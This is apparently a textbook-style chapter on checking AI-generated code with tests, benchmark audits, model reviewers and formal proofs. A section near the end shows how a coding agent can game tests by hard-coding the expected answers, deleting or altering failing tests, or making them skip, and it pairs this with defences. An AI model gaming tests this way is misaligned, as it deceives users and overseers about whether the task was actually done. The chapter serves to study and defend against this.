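Information-flow tracking would make questions about network requests more useful, because the user could learn that a request contains data from an SSH key. It follows data from the files it came from, much as data-flow analysis follows a visitor's input to a database call. Caper uses a simpler method and lists the files that a process read before it tried to connect. In one test, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies first read a file of passwords and then tried to contact an outside server. Caper's model blocked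 it. But reading a password before connecting doesn't prove a leak, because many programs need a password to log in.

Some remote actions can be reversed if the system prepares for it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, every tool first saves what it needs to undo its action. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the contents. Emails and payments can't be reversed this way, so the system delays them until the agents ahead in its order have committed their work. The delay means a conflict between agents won't require undoing an email, but it doesn't check whether the email is right.

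Gyawali and colleagues want online services to offer an "undo" for each request and to state how long it remains available. Each service would have to build its own, and some reversals would be incomplete. For example, a cloud provider might shut down a server that an agent had started by mistake but still charge for it.

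## Testing generated code

A trial run covers only one input, so testers try several and check each result against an oracle, a way of determining whether the output is correct. Writing tests that would fail if the code were wrong is harder than writing tests that pass.

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that splits a list into batches of a given size, and the model writes this:

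```python
def batches(items, size):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(items) // size):
        result.append(items[i * size:(i + 1) * size])
    return result
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down. With four items and a size of 2, the loop runs twice and the function returns two batches of two.

### From examples to properties

An example test states the expected result for one input:

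```python
assert batches([1, 2, 3, 4], 2) == [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
assert batches([5, 6, 7], 1) == [[5], [6], [7]]
assert batches([], 3) == []
```

All three tests pass, but the function is wrong. For the list 1, 2, 3 and a batch size of 2, the division gives 1, so the function returns `[[1, 2]]` and loses the 3. The tests miss this because the length of every list in them is a multiple of the batch size.

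Boundary cases are inputs at the point where a program's behaviour changes, such as an empty list or the largest number that a variable can hold. Here the behaviour changes when the last batch is exactly full, so a careful tester would try a batch size of 2 with one, two and three items. The function fails with one item and with three. A batch size of 0 is another boundary case. It crashes the function, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

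In a property-based test, the tester writes down a property and a library generates the inputs. One property of correct batches is that joining them gives back the original list. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, this becomes:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers(1, 10))
def test_nothing_lost(items, size):
    joined = [x for batch in batches(items, size) for x in batch]
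    assert joined == items
```

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it searches for a simpler input that also fails, which testers call shrinking. For this function, shrinking should end at `items=[0]` and `size=2`, where the result is an empty list. That failure is much easier to understand than one on 17 random numbers.

The tester didn't have to think of leftover items, but did have to choose a property that would expose the fault. Testing that no batch has more than `size` items would miss it, because the faulty function meets that rule on every input. Both properties are still worth testing, since a function that returned the whole list as one batch would pass the joining test but break the size rule.

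### Comparing one run with another

A metamorphic test compares the results of two related runs, so it can work even if nobody knows the right result for either. For example, adding one item to the list should add one item to the batches. The faulty function fails this test because, with a batch size of 2, it returns no items for either an empty list or a list of one. But it passes a similar test, which checks that adding a full batch to the front of the list adds one batch to the result. Both runs lose the same leftover items, so the comparison doesn't reveal the loss.

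The log-archiving script from earlier also has a metamorphic test. If the number of old log files doubles, the number of files in the archive should double. With paths of the same length as before, 2,000 files fit into one `tar` command, so the archive contains all 2,000. With 4,000 files, `xargs` runs `tar` twice, and the archive contains only about 1,850. The test fails, even if the tester doesn't know about the limit on command length. Going from 20 files to 40 would not have revealed the bug, because 40 files still fit into one command.

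A differential test runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. For example, suppose a model writes a function that splits a list into batches but drops leftover items. Python's `itertools.batched`, available since version 3.12, keeps those items, so comparing the two functions on random lists would soon expose the fault. Differential tests are most useful when someone is replacing or repairing a program and still has the old version.

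### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a fault appears on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a test generator produces. The probability that *n* independent random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one input in 1,000 triggers the fault, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a fault requires about 3/*p* tests.

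Random tests find the fault in `batches` easily. If the list has 0 to 19 items and the size is between 1 and 10, 139 of the 200 combinations trigger it, so ten random tests would all miss it only about seven times in a million. The overflow in Gemma's C++ program is much harder to find at random, because only the smallest number that an integer can hold triggers it. A generator that picked 32-bit integers evenly would need about 13 billion tests to have a 95% chance of trying that number. A single boundary test finds the overflow, so many property-testing libraries deliberately try extreme values more often.

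The fraction *p* depends on the generator. If a generator never creates more than 100 log files, *p* is zero for the archive fault, and no number of tests will find that fault. An input that is rare in testing may be common in use. The formula also assumes that the oracle detects the wrong result, and the rule about batch size would not detect it.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage is the share of a program that ran during its tests. Tools usually count lines, or branches such as the two outcomes of an `if`. Low coverage is informative, because a test can't find a fault in code that it never runs. High coverage is much less so. Consider this test:

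```python
def test_batches():
    batches([1, 2, 3], 2)
```

A test may run every line of a faulty function, giving 100% line coverage, and even use an input that triggers the fault. If the test has no assertion about the result, it still passes unless the function crashes.

Mutation testing checks whether tests can detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the tests again. If none of them fails, the changed version, called a mutant, has survived, which suggests a gap in the tests. Here is a correct version of the function:

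```python
def batches(items, size):
    result = []
    for i in range(0, len(items), size):
        result.append(items[i:i + size])
    return result
```

Three possible mutants of it give the following results:

| Change to the correct function | Call without an assertion | Three example tests | Joining property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the second item | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Put one item in every batch | Missed | Caught | Missed |
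| Stop before an incomplete batch | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The last mutant behaves like the model's original function. The examples and the property each miss one mutant, but together they catch all three.

Some mutants survive because they behave the same as the original code. For example, replacing `i + size` with `min(i + size, len(items))` has no effect, since a Python slice stops at the end of the list anyway. Someone has to rule out such mutants before treating survival as a sign of weak tests. Mutation testing is also slow for large programs, because every mutant needs another test run.

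### How often passing code is wrong

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model the project's code and a description of a problem (an issue). The model writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark runs tests written by the project's developers. At least one of these tests failed before the developers fixed the problem. A patch that passes the tests is called plausible, whether or not it is correct.

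Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined plausible patches from three coding agents. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran the project's other tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed.

To look for faults that no existing test would catch, the researchers had a model write differential tests, which compare each plausible patch with the developers' fix. In these tests, 29.6% of plausible patches behaved differently from the fix. Many of the differences were not clearly errors, because an issue often allows more than one behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong. Combining both kinds of evidence, they estimate that about 11% of plausible patches are incorrect.

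One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a mode where SymPy doesn't simplify expressions, its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, so the error message disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

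Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher rate by building stronger tests, in two stages:

1. A model writes new tests for the issue. The tool works out which nearby lines affect the fix or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
2. The model writes mutants of the developers' fix that pass the original tests. If an incorrect mutant also passes the new tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If a correct mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

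The researchers ran these tests on 11,041 plausible patches from the 30 leading agents on the benchmark at the end of 2025, and 2,184 patches (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The model's initial tests rejected at least one plausible patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for the remaining lines raised this number only to 198, while adding tests based on the mutants raised it to 251. The earlier tests had apparently run most of the relevant code but had not checked its results closely enough.

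The 19.8% may be too high, because the new tests can be unfair. The researchers inspected them by hand, found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and corrected those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of all 11,041. Some of the other rejections are debatable too. In one task for Django, a framework for building websites, 25 patches failed because they would not work if a database password were stored as a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

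A project's existing tests can be much weaker evidence of correctness than the tests in SWE-bench. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to make 212 small changes that people had already made to eight C projects. They ran each project's test suite where possible, and two doctoral students inspected every patch by hand. GPT-4o's patches passed in 124 of the 143 cases where the suite ran (87%), but the students judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct (33%).

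The gap was largest for FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 test suites, but only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches were correct. At least 46 of the 56 passing patches were therefore wrong. Many of the original changes had come without a new test, so the suite did not test for the bug being fixed. Eight of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches changed nothing, and a suite that passed before such a patch will also pass after it.

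GPT-4o is an old model, the other two are small, and each had only one attempt, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The test suites are weak regardless of the model. Before accepting a bug fix, someone should confirm that at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

Patches that pass their tests can also be unacceptable for reasons that the tests don't measure. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by models, most of which had passed the tests. About half of the passing patches would not have been merged, even after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). Their objections ranged from code that didn't solve the problem to code that ignored the project's style, so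 the rejection rate is not an error rate. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to a review.

### Fixes that only stop the crash

Security faults often come with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. A patch can stop the crash on this input without fixing the fault, so the input alone is not a sufficient test.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, checked whether patches for 112 past faults in 84 projects stopped the crash. As a stricter check, they also ran the test that the project's developers had added with their own fix, which usually tries inputs close to the one that caused the crash. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' test in only 60.7%. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' test.

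One of the faults was in `range`, a function that produces a sequence of values in the programming language PHP. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated the empty list as text. Raising an error whenever either value isn't text would stop the crash, but it would also break valid calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, in which PHP converts the text `'0'` to a number. PHP's older tests did not cover this call. The project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work, passed for 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches, so they did little to distinguish patches that repaired a fault from those that only hid its symptoms.

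Newer models passed the developers' tests more often, with the pass rate rising from 43.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 60.7% for Opus 4.7. Some of the patches that still failed may be reasonable, because a developers' test can also require a design choice that nobody could infer from the description of the fault.

### Tests that reject correct code

A test that requires more than the request does will reject some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention.

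In one task for Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. This name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. In a SymPy task, the developers fixed three issues at once. The model receives the description of only one, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The audit also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a model can pass an unfair test from memory. While working on a Django task, for example, GPT-5.2 recalled an option called `edit_only` from Django's release notes. The tests required this option, but the issue did not clearly ask for it.

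OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

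Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are unfair, and others are too weak. The engineers judged that weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. This helps explain how leading models could reach a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too weak or because the models guessed or had memorized what an unfair test required.

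A correct patch can also fail because of how the tests are run. Le and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a fault and sensibly updated a test file. Its edit conflicted with the evaluation's own edit to the same file, and the patch counted as a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

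Measuring both kinds of error requires a collection of correct and incorrect solutions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, assembled 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks. They asked coding agents to write tests for each task and ran those tests on every patch. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
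|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most incorrect patches but accepted only about half of the correct ones. An agent that relied on them would often discard or rewrite code that was already right. Fewer than one test suite in ten classified every patch correctly, although GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. Tests that pass this check can therefore still accept incorrect patches, reject correct ones, or both.

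The last column is a demanding measure because a task has about 133 patches on average, and one wrong verdict is enough to fail it. The labels are also imperfect, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, and more than half of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or unfair, but some doubtful cases remain. In a task for the web server Caddy, the official tests checked the order of a list of addresses, and a model's test ignored it. The model's test also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests did not. The issue mentions neither the order nor the error, so it's hard to say that either set of tests is right.

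A tester can use the same method on a small scale by running new tests on two or three correct solutions that work differently, and on a few wrong ones. If a correct solution fails, the test probably depends on a detail the request didn't specify.

### An existing test suite as the oracle

Tests that use a program only from the outside are less likely to depend on such details. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that relied on tests of this kind. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler prevents many memory errors. Claude wrote the new version in 11 days, working in about 50 automated workflows that Sumner supervised.

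Nobody could carefully read the million lines this added. But Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they don't depend on the language Bun is written in. The same tests, with about a million assertions, could therefore check both versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls these tests a conformance suite, meaning a set that any implementation has to pass.

An existing test suite is much more useful for checking a port than for checking a bug fix. FFmpeg's tests could not show whether a patch had fixed a bug they had never covered. The Bun port was supposed to behave like the old program, and the suite already tested much of that behaviour.

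Later in July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which suggests the port was already running on millions of devices. This shows that Anthropic trusted the port, but not how many faults it had. Sumner's account is also not independent, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

Passing the suite didn't show that the new code was free of memory errors or that people would be able to maintain it. The old Zig version had passed too, and still had many memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it. Bun's developers kept finding these even though they ran the suite with a memory checker on every change and continuously tested Bun with generated inputs. Rust's compiler can rule out many such errors, but not in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for some of the checks. The port closely followed the Zig code's structure,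 and Sumner planned to reduce its use of `unsafe` later.

Sumner therefore had at least two other instances of Claude review each change. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection to another program. The library would finish closing it a moment later, but Rust would free the connection's memory as soon as the current block of code ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and tried to free it again. The code compiled without an error, and a reviewer found the fault by reading the change.

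## Checking code with tests and reviews written by a model

The reviewer that found the memory fault in the Bun port was another instance of Claude, the model that had written the code. A review like this fails when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the writer.

A check is less useful the more often its author makes the same mistakes as the code's author. Suppose a model misreads 10 of 100 requests and writes a wrong program each time. Tests written by someone who understood the requests might catch 8 of these programs. If the same model also writes the tests and misreads the requests in the same way, all 10 could pass.

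### Tests that confirm a mistake

Suppose an online shop asks for a function that calculates shipping costs: "Orders of 50 euros or more ship free. Shipping for smaller orders costs 5 euros." A model writes this:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function charges 5 euros for an order of exactly 50, because it uses `>` where it should use `>=`. The two tests below check that case. A model that looked at the code could write the first, and someone who looked only at the request would write the second:

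```python
assert shipping(50) == 5   # from the code
assert shipping(50) == 0   # from the request
```

The first test passes, so the function appears to be correct. If somebody later fixes the function, this test will fail, and the fix will look like a new bug.

Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and added small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

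The procedure made the tests more likely to enforce faults in the code. As in existing test-writing tools, the model revised each test, for up to six rounds, until it passed on the code it had been given, so the model also revised tests that had failed because the code was wrong. Only the tests that still failed at the end could reveal a fault, and existing tools would have discarded them. A person who looked at those failures could have found some of the faults.

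After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still passed only on the faulty code. The faults were artificial, and the study simulated a developer who accepts tests without reading them, so a team that reviews its tests should keep fewer of these.

### Writing tests without seeing the code

The simplest remedy is to write the tests from the request before the code exists, so there is no code to copy a mistake from. For the shipping function, somebody could write the expected shipping cost for orders of 49.99, 50 and 50.01 euros. The shop's owner could confirm these numbers without reading any code.

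If the code already exists, the test writer can work without seeing it. For a model, this means a new session that contains the request and the function's name and inputs, but neither the code nor the conversation that produced it. The session also needs to run without access to the project's files, or the model can read the function there.

It also helps to hide some tests from whoever writes the code and run them only when the code is finished, so the writer can't adjust the code to those cases.

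Some evidence supports writing tests without seeing the code. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models written requirements for 10 real bugs in a Java library. The models' expected results matched the requirements more closely than they matched the existing program's behaviour. The sample was small, and Ma wrote the requirements by hand after comparing the faulty and corrected code, so they may have been clearer than an ordinary request. However, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, working out the intended behaviour before looking at the code barely improved the models' specifications.

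None of these remedies helps if the test writer misreads the request in the same way as the code writer. It's unclear from the shop's request whether a 55-euro order with a 10-euro discount ships free. If a model writes tests that expect free shipping for this order, then writes code that provides it, the tests will pass even if the shop meant free shipping to depend on the discounted total.

### What disagreement between programs can prove

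Comparing the outputs of several programs written for the same request also doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If each input has only one correct output, two programs that give different outputs for the same input can't both be right.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this fact to calculate a minimum error rate. They call the probability that two randomly chosen programs disagree on a random input the model's incoherence. The error rate is the probability that one randomly chosen program gives a wrong output. The argument has three steps:

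1. If two programs disagree, the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are.
2. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong.
3. Both programs come from the same model, so these two probabilities are equal. Disagreement is at most twice the error rate, and the error rate is at least half the disagreement.

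If programs disagree 12% of the time, for example, the error rate is at least 6%. It may be much higher, because the bound says nothing about programs that are wrong in the same way. Suppose a model writes the shipping function many times, sometimes with `>=` and sometimes with `>`. For an order of exactly 50 euros, the results would be:

| Share of programs that are right | Disagreement | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
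|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 16% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% | 80% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Disagreement between the programs doesn't show which answer is right, so it is the same in the first two rows. In the last row, every program makes the same mistake, so there is no disagreement. The choice of inputs also matters, because the programs give the same answer for every total except 50.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which were run on 1,000 generated inputs. On MBPP, the average disagreement between programs was 12%, which implies an error rate of at least 6%. The error rate measured against reference solutions was 30%. On HumanEval, the disagreement was 5.6% and the error rate was 10.5%. Some of the gap on MBPP may come from vague task descriptions that a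 model misreads the same way every time.

Disagreement still revealed many errors. A model's programs disagreed on at least one input in 69% of the MBPP tasks where they made errors, and in 66% of such HumanEval tasks. But when the programs never disagreed, they were still wrong 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval.

Writing more programs per task reveals more errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed errors in 40% of the tasks that had any, ten programs in 72%, and fifty in 81%. Generating the programs for the whole collection cost about $2, $9 and $44, respectively.

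Valentin and colleagues say that the method never raises a false alarm, but this is true only if each input has a single correct output. Otherwise, a disagreement may show only that the request is incomplete.

### Accepting the most common answer

Programs can also be grouped by what they do. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, describe a method that returns a program only if enough others behave the same way:

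1. A model writes many programs for the request, 100 in the main experiment.
2. A model also writes test inputs, without expected outputs.
3. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match.
4. If the largest group is big enough, the system returns a program from it. Otherwise it gives no answer.

The idea is that correct programs all behave alike, while random mistakes make programs fail in many different ways. A large group of programs that behave alike is therefore more likely to be correct than a small one.

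Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested this on 212 programming-contest tasks from LiveCodeBench, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. About 35% of the individual programs were correct. The system answered 36.8% of the tasks with a minimum group size that allowed about 2% errors, and 15.6% with a stricter minimum that allowed none. These figures leave out seven tasks with several valid outputs. The researchers seem to have set the minimum sizes using the same tasks, so the error rate on new tasks would probably be higher.

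On HumanEval, four incorrect programs came from groups large enough to be accepted, all because the model had misread the task. Adding one clarifying sentence to each task description fixed them. On LiveCodeBench, the programs in the largest group missed part of the description in 14 tasks and used an unsuitable algorithm in another 17. Taking more samples reduces the chance that a rare mistake looks common, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake often.

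### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers debated this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

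Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests and one from California failed 936. They had 325 failures in common, compared with the two or so expected if their failures had been independent.

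About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, not the specification.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

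*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

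The most common mistake was again geometric. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is huge, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 tests, which the other two programs in a group can outvote. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups failed 419 tests.

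*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 contest problems and 12 models. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made little difference. The study left out the largest models and any problems that most programs got right or most got wrong, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

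Comparing programs from different models is therefore better than comparing several from one. Even then, no pair of models did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time on its own. The best pair was right 97% of the time.

### Reviews by a model

A model can also read code and judge whether it is correct. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) had four models write C programs for 100 small tasks. Each model then reviewed its own programs and those of the other three. The researchers compared the reviews with the results of tests and a static analysis tool.

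The models were very poor at finding both incorrect and unsafe programs, and some strongly favoured one verdict regardless of the code. An accuracy score can hide this, so a reviewer's missed faults and false alarms need to be counted separately. The analysis tool found no safety problem in 87% to 96% of the programs, depending on the model that wrote them. A reviewer that called every program safe would therefore be right about 90% of the time while finding no faults.

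Dolcetti and colleagues found no sign that models judged their own code differently from other models' code. But even an impartial model can miss a fault in its own code, because it would make the same mistake again. The results on shared failures are therefore a good reason to use a different model as the reviewer.

The four models (two versions of Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mixtral) are old and mostly small, so current models probably review code better. They still make mistakes, as the model that judged specifications did in the 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues.

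Models do better when given evidence about the code or command. In Dolcetti and colleagues' study, models repaired 59% of incorrect programs when told which tests had failed, and 89% of unsafe programs when given the analysis tool's warning. The model that approved commands in Caper raised far fewer false alarms when it also saw what each command had done.

A reviewer's claims are also easier to check if each one comes with an input that shows the fault. If the reviewer only writes "The comparison may be wrong", somebody has to investigate. A

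 comment such as "`shipping(50)` returns 5, but orders of 50 euros should ship free according to the request" can be confirmed by running the call once and reading the request.

### Passing tests without doing the task

An agent that can see the tests can write code that passes them without doing what the user asked. If the visible tests for the shipping function use totals of 30, 50 and 80 euros, this version passes all of them:

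```python
def shipping(total):
    return {30: 5, 50: 0, 80: 0}.get(total, 5)
```

An agent could pass the tests with code that stores the three expected answers and charges 5 euros for everything else, including an order of 60. It could also delete a failing test, change the expected value or make the test skip itself. Testers call this gaming the tests. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, because if its only goal is to make the tests pass, it has no reason to prefer a real solution.

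In the study by Le and colleagues, some security patches stopped a crash but failed the developers' own test, which shows that a pass can be misleading. Some of those failures were probably honest mistakes, so they don't measure gaming alone. A pass could also be misleading in the test-writing experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, because the model could always produce a passing test by asserting whatever the faulty code returned.

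Several precautions make it harder for an agent to game the tests. The agent can work with read-only copies of the tests, or the system can restore the original test files before the final run. Hidden tests that use different inputs can catch hard-coded answers, and a property-based test generates new inputs each time it runs. Someone should also read any change the agent makes to a test. Allowing the agent to report that a test contradicts the request gives it an alternative to forcing the test to pass.

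Hidden tests lose their value if the agent keeps receiving their results. After 20 rounds of being told "test 7 still fails", the agent can fit its code to that test without seeing it. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) addresses the same problem in systems that improve their tests over many rounds. It uses one set of real past faults to select the tests and a separate set to measure how good they are. A team can split its hidden tests in a similar way, using some for feedback while the agent works and saving the rest for a single run at the end.

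## Proving that code meets its specification

The shipping function that stores three expected answers can pass every visible test. A verifier given the shop's rule as its specification would reject it, because the function charges 5 euros for an order of 60.

A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, including values random tests would almost never hit, such as the one integer that made Gemma's C++ program overflow. Deductive verification does this by turning a program and its contract into logical formulas. If all the formulas are true, the program meets the contract.

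### Turning a loop into formulas

Suppose a model writes this Dafny method to add up the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```dafny
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The line with `requires` is the precondition, and the line with `ensures` is the postcondition. The postcondition uses the formula for this sum, n(n + 1)/2, with both sides doubled to avoid a division. For `n` = 4, the sum is 10, and 2 × 10 = 4 × 5.

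The two lines with `invariant` are loop invariants, conditions that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. Dafny can't try every `n`, so it uses the invariants to reason about one arbitrary pass. As Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, explain, a verifier treats an invariant as both the precondition and the postcondition of the loop's body. Here that produces three formulas:

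1. **Before the loop:** `i` and `s` are both 0. If n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 2 × 0 = 0 × 1, so the invariants hold.
2. **During one pass:** Suppose that 0 ≤ i < n and 2s = i(i + 1). The body adds 1 to `i` and then adds the new `i` to `s`. Twice the new sum is i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2), as the invariant requires. The new `i` is also at most `n`.
3. **After the loop:** The loop stops when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n, `i` must equal `n`, so 2s = n(n + 1), which is the postcondition.

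Dafny also proves that the loop ends, because n − i falls by 1 on each pass and can't drop below 0.

To check a formula, Dafny uses a solver to look for values that would make it false. If there are none, the formula holds for every `n`. Swapping the two lines in the loop's body would make the method leave `n` out of the sum. Twice the new sum would be i(i + 3), which is always 2 less than the required (i + 1)(i + 2), so Dafny would reject the method.

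A proof can fail even when the code is correct. Without the line `0 <= i <= n`, the solver could choose `n` = 0, `i` = 1 and `s` = 1. Those values satisfy the other invariant and end the loop, but they violate the postcondition. The real loop never reaches that state, but Dafny relies on the invariants to rule it out, so it reports a false error until somebody adds the missing line. Such annotations can be longer than the program. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a 16-line C function that adds a value to the end of a list needs 34 lines of annotations.

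Dafny's integers have no upper limit. A Java version would need a stricter precondition, because the sum would overflow an `int` once `n` reached 65,536.

### Proof assistants

A Dafny user has to trust the program that produces the formulas and the solver that checks them, and both are large. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) separate finding a proof from checking it. Someone could prove the formula for the sum by induction, showing that it holds for 0 and that, if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. The proof assistant expands this proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic.

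The kernel should reject any wrong step, no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels, so a user can check the same proof with more than one program.

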